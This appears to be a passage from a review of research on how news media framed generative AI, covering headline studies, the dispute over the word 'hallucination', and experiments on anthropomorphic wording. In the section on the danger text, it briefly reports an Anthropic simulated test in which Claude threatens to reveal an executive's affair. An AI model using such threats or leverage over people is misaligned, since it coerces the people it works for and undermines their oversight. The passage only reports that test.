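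Roe and Perkins studied only headlines, which editors write to attract attention, and their collection ended in May 2023, an unusually alarming month. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology that month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate. Of the 671 headlines, 195 came from May. The 37 percent figure is good evidence of what British headline writers stressed in early 2023, but weaker evidence of what the articles contained or what newspapers published later.

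The sample used by Yadlin and Marciano leans further toward alarm. From 16,600 items, they selected the three days with the most coverage: 7 February, after Google unveiled Bard; 2 May, after Hinton's departure; and 16 May, the day of Altman's testimony. They divided each story into parts, such as the setting, the event that causes trouble and the resolution. Two fears stood out in the political coverage, that machines might outgrow human control and that people such as authoritarian leaders might exploit them. On two of the three days, though, the main story was a prominent person discussing the dangers of AI. Yadlin and Marciano chose these days to make close reading manageable and did not present them as statistically representative.

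Together, the studies suggest that most articles in the first year had a neutral or positive tone, that warnings became more common, and that headlines stressed danger more than the article text did. The comparison between headlines and text is rough because no team coded both parts of the same articles by the same rules.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected an average of 132 AI news articles a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month after it. With that much growth, a type of story could make up a smaller share of AI news and still reach far more readers.

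### How much of the coverage concerned errors

Nobody has a reliable count of the news stories about chatbot errors that people could have read, and the number matters if those stories misled the public. Roe and Perkins come closest. They placed 77 headlines, or 11 percent, in a category called "negative capabilities", which their discussion describes as covering mistakes and failures that had already happened. Examples include a wrong answer from Google's Bard that preceded a fall in the company's shares, and a mayor's threat to sue because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery.

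In their table of themes, Roe and Perkins define the same category differently, as unethical techniques for committing crimes or harming others. A headline about criminals using ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails would fit that definition, but readers would learn from it that the program works well. Roe and Perkins also counted no headlines from *The Times* in this category, yet one of their three examples, about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam, came from *The Times*. The true share of error stories could be well below 11 percent if many of the 77 headlines concerned crime, or above it if they filed some error stories under other themes.

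Other studies offer only indirect evidence. Ryazanov and colleagues had two annotators code 200 danger-related sentences from after ChatGPT's release. One put 11 sentences under "specific reported cases" and 56 under broad or unspecified dangers, and the other put 7 and 61. Talk of danger in the news was thus mostly about what AI might do. This is weaker evidence about coverage of small factual mistakes, because a report that a chatbot gave the wrong date may not contain any danger-related words.

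No word for an error is among the 30 most frequent words in Karanouh's headlines. The 30th, "startup", occurs 169 times, so any single term such as "wrong" or "hallucination" appeared in at most about 2 percent of the headlines. Many headlines about errors would use neither word.

Studies that count articles by topic can miss stories about errors. Xian and colleagues sorted articles into subjects such as business, education and healthcare, with no category for failures. They found a surge in articles about corporate technology in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023 and suggested that the launches of Bard and the new Bing might explain it. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing appeared in the same period, just after Bard's error about the telescope, so the surge may also include many stories about failures. The published categories can't separate these from stories about the launches.

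The word "hallucination" has received a little more attention. Yadlin and Marciano gave "hallucinations of a machine" its own subcategory, and several of the reports they quote explained the term. NPR, the US public radio network, described it as "confidently stating things that are just straight-up made up", so its audience was unlikely to take the word literally. Yadlin and Marciano did not count how often journalists explained the term. They also missed the best-known factual error of the period, Bard's mistake, because Reuters reported it on 8 February, one day after the first of their three sampling dates.

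*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used software that learns which words tend to appear in similar contexts. It placed "hallucination" close to Bard and its successor Gemini, while ChatGPT was closer to words about education. These associations don't show how many articles used "hallucination" or whether Google's products made more mistakes.

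*How Not to* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) describes how AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated systems, tried and failed to fill the gap. Its staff collected more than 30,000 articles from nine European outlets, partly to find out whether newspapers covered "cases of automated systems gone wrong". They labeled 150 articles by hand and used ChatGPT to classify the rest. ChatGPT's labels were fairly accurate by statistical standards but not accurate enough to support conclusions, and the staff could not tell why it had chosen some of them. They also found hand labeling difficult because an article might describe a catastrophe and then explain that it was unlikely.

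*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) builds an index of "AI anxiety" from 1,682 headlines in European and American newspapers, and *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examines ethical concerns, quoted sources and responsibility in elite US media. No published study appears to have counted factual-error stories and misbehavior stories separately, or measured how many error stories used "hallucination" instead of a plainer word. These studies also don't cover the incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Claims that such stories misled the public on a large scale therefore rest on famous examples, as do confident claims that they were too rare to matter.

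### Who was quoted

The evidence about whose views reached readers is better. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the Statement frame, which covers quotations and other reported speech, grew from 2.5 to 3.5 percent of all frames after ChatGPT's release. The Leadership frame, which mostly referred to executives, lawmakers and heads of government, grew from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. These figures count frames in the text, so they don't show how many words each person got. Part of the growth in the Statement frame also came from reporters starting to write that an AI had "said" something.

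Yadlin and Marciano found that journalists extensively quoted Altman, Hinton, and US senators such as Richard Blumenthal and Chris Coons, which was to be expected given the days they chose. But other evidence also suggests that coverage focuses on the industry. "Google" appears 476 times in Karanouh's headlines and "Microsoft" 441 times, compared with 36 for "bias" and 32 for "copyright". Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* likewise concludes that the *New York Times* centers its AI coverage on commercial technology companies.

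In the CJR article, Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics program at Santa Clara University, said that coverage tends to follow companies' own claims about what their technology will do. The article's figures are consistent with his view. Online coverage took off only about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, around the time that BuzzFeed, Microsoft and Google announced their own plans for chatbots. On television, business channels covered ChatGPT more than general cable news did, and CNBC covered it most.

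The choice of sources matters for beliefs about capability because a warning can also be a strong claim about what a product can do. Altman told the Senate that he worried about AI models' general ability to manipulate and persuade people. A coder would reasonably mark that statement as negative, but a reader who believed it would probably conclude that chatbots were powerful. Sentiment scores therefore cannot show whether coverage led people to overestimate or underestimate AI, because both this kind of warning and a report about an invented court case can be scored as negative.

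### How often reports described AI as an agent

Estimates of anthropomorphic language range from about 2 percent to 88 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues produced the low figure by counting sentences in which AI fills a role that normally belongs to a person, such as someone who knows, believes or speaks. These fell from 3.2 percent of sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release to 2.3 percent after it, although their number grew from 190 to 1,011.

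The fall in the percentage is weak evidence that reporters became more careful. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from a single type of article, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age, and such articles later became less common. The search pattern also matched phrases such as "AI" and "the AI" but not "ChatGPT", so it missed sentences in which ChatGPT "said" or "believed" something unless they also gave such a role to "AI". Once ChatGPT was well known, reporters could describe it by name in human terms more often without raising the percentage.

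At the other extreme, *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) reports that 88 percent of news articles contained anthropomorphic descriptions of AI. Part of the difference comes from counting articles instead of sentences. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected have about eight sentences on AI each. If 2.3 percent of those sentences were anthropomorphic and randomly distributed across articles, nearly a fifth of the articles would contain at least one. Broader definitions probably explain the rest of the gap. The same study found anthropomorphic descriptions in 74 percent of abstracts from a leading language technology conference, so the style was common among the researchers who build these systems as well as among journalists.

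Nguyen and Wischnewski drew a more useful distinction between agentic language, which presents a model as something that acts, and mentalistic language, which also gives it human-like thought. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" would be agentic, and "ChatGPT thought the essay was good" would be mentalistic. They began with 1,631 articles that focused on large language models, about 9 percent of their collection, and hand-coded 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. Agentic language appeared in 45.5 percent of the articles and mentalistic language in 8.8 percent. The coders agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

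Nguyen and Wischnewski found no sentences that attributed feelings or experiences to a model, but their method would tend to miss the kind that appeared in coverage of Sydney. In the headline that quoted Bing's chatbot as wanting to be alive, for example, the subject of the quoted sentence is "I", not the name of a model. The result still suggests that reporters seldom made such claims in their own voice, and that stories like Roose's were unusual.

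Explicit corrections, such as a statement that a chatbot does not understand what it writes, were also uncommon. Only about 6 percent of the sentences with a model as subject denied its agency. Mentalistic language varied by outlet but not significantly by region. The *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used more of it than expected. This pattern suggests that the habits of particular newsrooms mattered more than national culture.

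The human terms used for chatbots were not always flattering. Some articles repeated companies' descriptions of their products, while others used human terms as a convenient way to explain what a program does. Critics used them too, for example calling chatbots "bullshitters", a word for people who don't care whether what they say is true.

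## The dispute over the word "hallucination"

"Hallucination" has drawn more objections than any other human term that reporters apply to chatbots. Critics say that using the word implies that software can perceive, excuses the companies that sell the software, or both. Some accounts credit the wrong people with coining the term, which computer scientists were using decades before ChatGPT.

### From computer vision to the press

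The earliest use of the word in computing that *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) discusses is from 1982, when John Tait complained that FRUMP, an early program for summarizing English texts, suffered from a "hallucination of matches". It found the content it was searching for whether or not the text contained it. Tait thought that a program that had trouble with a text should report that it could not process it and produce no analysis. Researchers now want chatbots to do much the same instead of guessing.

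Image researchers used the word approvingly. In 1985 Eric Mjolsness designed a system to clean up pictures of fingerprints, and he called the stage in which a network produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input "hallucination". Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces", presented at a conference in 2000, describes a program that turned a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharper one. The program was designed to add pixels that were plausible guesses, and Baker and Kanade called these pixels hallucinated. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes hallucination in this field as an asset.

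In work on text, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that language models could hallucinate web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2018 researchers working with Google used the word for machine translations unrelated to the original text. They warned that even rare cases could make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a very bad translation. By July 2021 Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 could hallucinate, which it defined as making "confident statements that are not true". Meta put a similar warning on Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

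The New York Times explained the chatbot sense of "hallucination" on 10 January 2023, before Kevin Roose's 16 February column about his conversation with Bing, to which some accounts trace it. Grammarphobia's blog post *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) quotes the January article, which said that a chatbot might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and that AI researchers called such untruths "hallucination". In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, the computer scientist Usama Fayyad says instead that Google popularized the term in response to ChatGPT. Google may have helped to spread it, but Meta's warnings came first.

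The writer Naomi Klein has argued that the builders and promoters of AI settled on "hallucination" because it feeds a myth about their machines. Pearson sympathizes with her but finds no sign that anyone coined the word deliberately, since researchers had introduced it several times before the AI boom. AI companies can still benefit from the word even if they didn't invent it. OpenAI kept using it despite conceding, in a footnote to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that the term may suggest human traits and lead to "incorrect mental models of how the model learns".

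### A word without an agreed definition

Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023. They found 3,753 records that mentioned AI and hallucination, of which 333 defined the term for language models or borrowed a definition from another paper. The papers did not use the term consistently. Even among papers on translation, one team described hallucinations as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Before ChatGPT, hardly any definitions came from outside computer science. More than half of the definitions in the final collection came from papers about academic work or health.

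A second survey of the field reached a similar conclusion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that audited 103 papers on language technology and surveyed 171 practitioners. The study found that definitions had drifted and that researchers' definitions differed from what affected users experienced.

Most of the 333 definitions describe hallucination as plausible text without proper support, but they disagree about what should support it. The older definitions, from translation and summarization, compare the output with a source document, so a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original article contains a hallucination. Definitions that became common from 2021 compare the output with facts about the world. Under these, the true addition is not a hallucination, but a faithful summary of a false article may contain one.

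Google's statement that AI Overviews generally did not "hallucinate" was defensible under the older definition, because the advice to put glue on pizza had a real source. But Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023 and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023*, defined it as producing false information and presenting it "as if true and factual". The glue advice fits that definition, so a reader who knew only the dictionary's sense could have thought Google was denying an error it had admitted.

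### Whether the word implies a mind

The best-known objection comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She told the language columnist Ben Zimmer in 2023 that the word wrongly "suggests that the language model is having perceptions and experiences". Zimmer repeated her comments in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"* (2024), a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Bender proposed "synthesized ungrounded text" instead, which Zimmer admitted might be a mouthful.

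Her argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the word. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so only something that perceives can hallucinate. A language model processes text and, as far as anyone knows, has no perceptual experience, so "ChatGPT hallucinated" is false if taken literally. Critics add that readers absorb part of the literal meaning and start to think of the chatbot as a flawed mind. In the Northeastern University article, Fayyad says the word also attributes intent, understanding and a normal state of rationality to the model.

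In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie extend this objection to a whole vocabulary, rejecting "mistakes" and "make up" along with "hallucinating". They would rather say what people use a system for than what it is good at. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, starting with himself. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to show that it understood something.

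Bender and Inie also claim that describing AI in human terms promotes misplaced trust, but this claim needs more support than their others. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who credited ChatGPT with more capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often, so a word that made chatbots seem more sentient might not make people rely on them more. A word that made chatbots seem more intelligent would be more likely to increase reliance, but "hallucination" may not have that effect because it describes a failure.

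Another objection concerns people who hallucinate. Bender worried that the word makes light of a serious symptom. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and Nielbo made a similar complaint in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, arguing that the metaphor links AI's faults with mental illness and may undermine efforts to reduce stigma. This objection could hold even if the word didn't affect what people believe about chatbots.

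### Blame and indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, from the liar, who tries to hide it. In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and his colleagues argue that a chatbot produces convincing text in the same way whether the result is true or false. Inventing a court case is therefore not a lapse like Macbeth's, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a floating dagger. On this view, "hallucination" also misleads readers about a chatbot's true answers, because it implies that they come from a system that usually sees the world correctly.

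The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had made a similar case in the Undark article *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). Their example was ChatGPT's statement that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants. They thought the program was working as designed, since its makers built it to guess when its training data ran out.

Another objection concerns responsibility. People don't choose their hallucinations and no one else designs them, so the word presents a false answer as something that happened to the chatbot. Readers may then forget to ask who released a product that guesses. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, says the term makes a predictable failure seem like an almost charming quirk and lets companies avoid blame. He adds that it makes the problem seem mysterious, when it has ordinary causes such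 as incomplete training data and a lack of fact-checking.

The claim about indifference is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train chatbots to be more accurate, and Müller and colleagues cite evidence that larger models assign fairly realistic probabilities to their own answers on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These models therefore contain some information about whether an answer is likely to be right, even if the answer doesn't show it. Hicks and his colleagues also argued that "hallucination" wrongly suggests that connecting a chatbot to real sources would fix the problem, and that attempts to do this had failed. That was too pessimistic, since web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

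The word "bullshit" can also suggest that a chatbot has a mind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks and his colleagues, argues that they misapplied Frankfurt's idea to something that isn't an agent. They had tried to avoid this problem by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the intention to the designers, who built a persuasive program without taking enough care to make it truthful. This keeps attention on the company, but a headline saying that a chatbot "bullshits" would not explain any of it. Readers could easily imagine a shameless talker, which is at least as human as the confused one suggested by "hallucinates."

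### Confabulation, or no metaphor at all

Others prefer a different medical term, "confabulation." In clinical use, people confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with a false account that they believe. Benj Edwards proposed the term for chatbots in Ars Technica in 2023 because he saw a "creative gap-filling principle at work" in them, and the psychologist Gregg Henriques later proposed it in Psychology Today. The term appeals to them because it places the fault in how an account is produced rather than in perception, and explicitly excludes deceit. In August 2023 the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton also recommended it to doctors as less stigmatizing. Thornton was criticizing an article by the physician Teva Brender, who agreed to give up "hallucination." But Brender replied that "confabulation" might also make the software seem alive, because saying it has no intention to deceive raises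 the question of what intentions it has.

Pantsar and Fabry's *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) rejects all three terms. It relies on conceptual metaphor theory, which treats a metaphor as a mapping from a familiar domain to a less familiar one. People who say "I'm a little rusty today" use what they know about machines to describe their minds. A metaphor fails if the two domains are too dissimilar, if they have no workable mapping, or if the supposedly familiar domain is unclear.

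Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in all of these ways. Hallucinating is a form of perceiving, but chatbots lack conscious perception, and writing a sentence is an action. Researchers also disagree about what human hallucinations are. "Confabulation" has as many meanings as "hallucination", and its narrower sense involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, but a chatbot has no such past. "Bullshit", even the soft kind, implies a speaker with an agenda. Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by writing "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

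They anticipate the reply that this is only a way of speaking. They say most people understand that a thermostat has no desires, but it is less clear with a program that holds a conversation and apologizes when corrected. Some readers may therefore take the metaphor literally.

Pantsar and Fabry's standard for a successful metaphor seems too strict for journalism. They allow a mapping to be partial, and there is an obvious partial mapping here, since Macbeth and a chatbot that cites an imaginary case both present something that does not exist as though it did. Cognitive scientists may care that Macbeth is perceiving and the chatbot is writing, but a newspaper reader may need only the resemblance. Pantsar and Fabry answer that ordinary people also disagree about mental concepts, citing research on "vision", "pain" and "lying". That research makes disagreement about "hallucination" likely,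 but it doesn't show that the disagreement confuses anyone about chatbots.

Critics of "hallucination" also disagree about plainer alternatives. Fayyad recommends "error" and compares chatbots' errors to those in economic forecasts, which users expect and allow for. Bender and Inie object to "mistakes" because it also describes chatbots in human terms.

### The case for keeping the word

One defense of the word is that people already understand it. Reporters have often explained the term when they used it, as NPR did, and the dictionary definition mentions neither perception nor illness. Grammarphobia also found that in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century English, to hallucinate was to blunder or be mistaken, and that the sense of perceiving absent things came later, in the 1640s. This history shows that the link with perception is not fixed, but few modern readers know it, so it is weak evidence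 of what the word now brings to mind.

There is less evidence that people understand the word than its popularity suggests. Maleki and colleagues note that searches for "hallucinate" on Dictionary.com rose 46 percent in 2023. People look up words they have seen but are unsure about, so the rise is as much a sign of confusion as of familiarity. Maleki and colleagues also list a Forbes article that used "AI hallucination" in a different sense, to mean unrealistic ideas about achieving human-level AI.

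A stronger defense is that the word warns people about a particular kind of failure. "Error" usually suggests a slip by someone who could have got it right. A lawyer who hears that a chatbot makes errors in citations might check the page numbers. If she hears that it hallucinates citations, she has more reason to check whether the cases exist, as Steven Schwartz needed to do in *Mata v. Avianca*. Meta's early notices used the word to caution users in this way.

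KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* adds that "mistake" can mislead too. If a student answers a true-or-false test by flipping a coin, it is odd to ask how he got an easy question wrong. The columnist therefore applies "hallucinations" to everything a chatbot produces, true or false. Pearson reaches a similar position by drawing on Baker and Kanade, whose program hallucinated all the pixels it added, including the ones that happened to be right. In this sense, the word conveys the same indifference to truth that led the philosophers to choose "bullshit". Newspapers usually apply it only to false answers, which is the usage that Hicks and his colleagues criticize.

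Some researchers keep the term because the problem needs a name. *New sources of inaccuracy?* treats hallucination as a distinct subject that includes both how the false output arises and how people respond to its authoritative tone. Müller and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the term but observe that users still encounter confidently stated falsehoods, whatever they are called, and have to decide what to do about them.

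### What the arguments predict about readers

Both sides make claims about readers that experiments can settle but analysis of the word can't. The experiments must change only the wording, and each claim must be stated as a falsifiable prediction. The table below covers experiments in which readers see the same report of a chatbot's failure with different words for the failure.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
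|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" implies a mind | Mind attribution, especially for experience, is higher after "hallucinated" than after "gave a false answer" | Ratings are equal or lower |
| It makes false answers look like exceptions | Readers of "hallucinated" expect more of the chatbot's other answers to be true than readers of "bullshitted" do | They expect the same number or fewer |
| It shifts blame from the company | Readers of "hallucinated" blame the developer less than readers of "gave a false answer" do | They blame the developer as much or more |
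| It makes the problem mysterious | Fewer readers of "hallucinated" can pick out a technical cause, or think that the company could reduce the problem | Just as many can, or more |
| "Confabulation" fits better | Readers of "confabulated" more often choose "filled a gap with a plausible guess" as the explanation than readers of "hallucinated" do | They choose it no more often, or don't know the word |
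| All the mental metaphors mislead | Readers of "factually incorrect" understand the failure better than readers of any of the three metaphors | At least one metaphor works as well |
| "Hallucination" is a useful warning | Readers of "hallucinated a citation" are more likely to check that the source exists than readers of "made an error in a citation" | They are no more likely to check |

Some of these predictions can be true at the same time. A reader might attribute more experience to a chatbot that "hallucinated" and also trust its citations less. The effect on blame could even be the opposite of the one predicted, if people think worse of a company for selling a product that hallucinates than for selling one that makes errors.

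By Bender and Inie's standard, "made up" is just as human a description as "hallucinated". If an experiment found no difference between the two, that might mean that neither phrase affects mind attribution, or that both raise it by the same amount. Only a third version, such as "the output was false", could separate those possibilities. Failure to find a difference is also weak evidence in a small sample, so a Bayes factor in favor of no effect would be clearer evidence against the critics than a result that merely missed statistical significance.

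Two of the objections don't depend on what readers come to believe about chatbots. Pantsar and Fabry want researchers to use precise terms in their own work, however the public understands them. Østergaard and Nielbo are concerned with people who have schizophrenia, and testing their claim would require asking readers about those people instead of about AI.

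## Experiments that change only the words used to describe AI

No published experiment appears to have compared "hallucination" with a plainer word and then measured trust, blame or support for regulation. Researchers have tested the broader idea behind the critics' predictions, that describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Four experiments with nearly 2,400 participants in total found little or no effect on most outcomes. There is weak evidence that wording affects blame.

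### Matched articles about the same technology

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked US adults for their views on AI before and after the participants read a text of seven or eight pages. They recruited 900 people through the survey platform Prolific between January and May 2026, and 815 remained after they excluded those who did badly on a reading test. Four groups of 162 to 191 people read about either large language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests films and products), in either anthropomorphic or plain language. A fifth group of 97 read about the dangers of AI.

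The packet on language models contained excerpts from an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature in *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. The researchers swapped verbs associated with people for more mechanical ones, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also changed who was acting, so that "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". One passage concerns models that fail at arithmetic for a long time and then suddenly succeed. In the anthropomorphic version they "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on", while in the plain version their accuracy suddenly improves.

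The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The question closest to perceived capability was whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. Hou and colleagues didn't ask how accurate chatbots are today, whether chatbots have minds, or whether participants trusted them.

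To isolate the effect of the words, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of wording = (after − before, anthropomorphic version) − (after − before, plain version)

Suppose readers rate the value of safety testing from 1 to 5. The average rises from 3.0 to 3.4 in the anthropomorphic group and from 3.2 to 3.5 in the plain group. The estimated effect of the wording is the difference between these increases, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A researcher who compared only the final scores would wrongly conclude that anthropomorphic language had lowered the ratings, because that group started lower.

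In the real data, participants rated AI's effect on society, with higher scores being more positive. Scores rose from 2.20 to 2.33 among readers of the anthropomorphic text on language models and from 1.84 to 1.97 among readers of the plain text. Both groups rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect of the wording is zero. A survey taken only after the reading would have shown a gap of 0.36, which researchers might have attributed to the wording.

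Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The calculation requires an assumption about how large an effect would be if it existed. They used a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. They treated values above 3 as at least moderate evidence for an effect, values below 1/3 as at least moderate evidence for no effect, and values in between as inconclusive.

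| Outcome | Wording, both technologies | Wording, language models only | Danger text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Developer's responsibility | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| AI's responsibility | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Loss of human control | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| AI as good as doctors | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Preference for AI over doctors | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
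| AI as good as teachers | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| Preference for AI over teachers | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| AI will replace experts | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.60 |
| AI can replace human interaction | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| All six work questions combined | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Value of safety testing | 0.13 | 0.33 | 36.87 |
| Effect on society | 0.12 | 0.15 | 147,324 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, compared with seven for language models alone. Only one result leaned toward an effect of wording, on whether AI will be as good as human teachers, and its Bayes factor of 1.60 is inconclusive by the researchers' own cut-offs. An ordinary significance test for that outcome gave a p-value of .052, before any correction for testing 13 outcomes. The texts about recommendation systems showed no sign of the same effect.

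These results are stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Hou and colleagues called half a point on a five-point scale "small but meaningful", although that is more than any shift the danger text produced. When they repeated the analysis assuming that effects would typically be half as large, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No outcome reached the cut-off for an effect under either assumption. Anthropomorphic language could therefore still have a small immediate effect, which might matter if millions of people read it.

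### The text that did change opinions

The text about danger combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic in which Claude, in a simulated test, threatens to reveal an executive's affair. Average ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factor of 147,324 for society means that the data fit a change far better than no change, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. The drop of 0.40 is less than half the distance between neighboring answers such as "slightly positive" and "neutral".

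Hou and colleagues calculated these two results from before-and-after changes in one group of 97 people, without a comparison group. This design is weaker than the one they used for wording, because people might answer differently the second time for other reasons. However, the other four groups answered the same questions twice and their average scores on both outcomes rose slightly, so answering twice is unlikely to explain the fall.

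The missing comparison matters more for the question of losing control over AI, where the danger text seems to have had no clear effect. The researchers asked about different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme, including one that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 among readers of the danger text, by 0.29 and 0.41 among readers of the two texts on language models, and by about 0.7 among readers of the texts on recommendation systems. The danger text may well have led readers to express more worry about control than they otherwise would have.

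Those figures also suggest that topic mattered among the supposedly neutral texts. Agreement fell about 0.37 points less after participants read about language models than after they read about recommendation systems. The difference between anthropomorphic and plain wording was only 0.12 points for language models and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues did not present this comparison as a test of content, but on this question the articles' topic seems to have mattered more than their wording.

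The experiment can't show which part of the danger text changed people's minds, because the researchers didn't change its language and readers got alarming claims and anthropomorphic descriptions together. It does show that a single reading session could change answers to at least two of the questions, so it is harder to dismiss the wording results by saying that nobody changes their mind in an hour.

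Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to count the anthropomorphic phrases and checked a sample by hand. Readers of the danger text used more of these phrases after reading it. The researchers call this strong evidence, although the Bayes factor of 2.671 is below their own cut-off of 3. Among readers of the texts on language models, the evidence clearly favored no difference between the two wordings (Bayes factor of about 18), so people didn't seem to pick up anthropomorphic language simply by reading it.

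### Trust in products described in human terms

One of the most common arguments against anthropomorphic language is that it leads people to misplace their trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people recruited through Prolific. They invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two shopping assistants or two systems for diagnosing health problems. For each product, they wrote an anthropomorphic description and a plain one, both under 80 words. Participants saw one product in each pair described anthropomorphically and the other described plainly, with the styles assigned at random. They then chose the product they would trust more for their own use or the one they thought would give users better output.

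Participants chose the product with the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51.0 percent) when asked about their own trust, and 2,529 times out of 4,968 (50.9 percent) when asked about output. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Because each person made several choices, the data are somewhat less informative than the totals suggest, but an overall preference of even 53 or 54 percent would probably have been detectable.

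The preference varied by product. For both recommender systems and personal assistants, people picked the anthropomorphic version about 56 percent of the time when asked about their own trust. In the first of two studies, the descriptions of these products used words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", and those words seemed to have increased trust. In the second, the researchers described the same products with words for acting, such as "collect" and "choose", and used the thinking words for tutoring and shopping products instead. The preference stayed with the recommenders and assistants. Something about those products seems to make anthropomorphic descriptions more appealing, with either kind of word.

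Participants' comments suggest why the words mattered so little. Many people distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage. One wrote that they would trust AI more to carry goods than to carry people. Because participants had to pick one product from each pair, the experiment could not have detected a style of description that raised or lowered their trust in every AI product.

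The null result is more credible because the team that obtained it included Inie and Bender, who later claimed that anthropomorphic language promotes misplaced trust. Their own experiment did not support that claim, at least for short product descriptions. They also counted biological metaphors such as "neural nets" as anthropomorphic. By that standard, the plain texts used by Hou and colleagues still contained an anthropomorphic term, "neural network".

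A label can suggest human qualities even without anthropomorphic verbs. Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy" because trust implies good will, and prefer "reliable", which implies only steady performance. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people recruited online guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then judged three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers and rated such technology in general.

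On five-point scales, the "trustworthy" group gave the AI an average of 3.50 for blame and the "reliable" group gave it 3.52. Accountability ratings were 3.47 and 3.53. The groups also didn't differ significantly in their confidence about using the system, or in whether they considered the technology competent. The "trustworthy" group was more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about people's well-being, and its odds of giving a more favorable answer were roughly 60 percent higher. It was also more likely to say that the technology would be easy to learn, but that result only just reached significance and could easily be due to chance, given how many questions the researchers tested.

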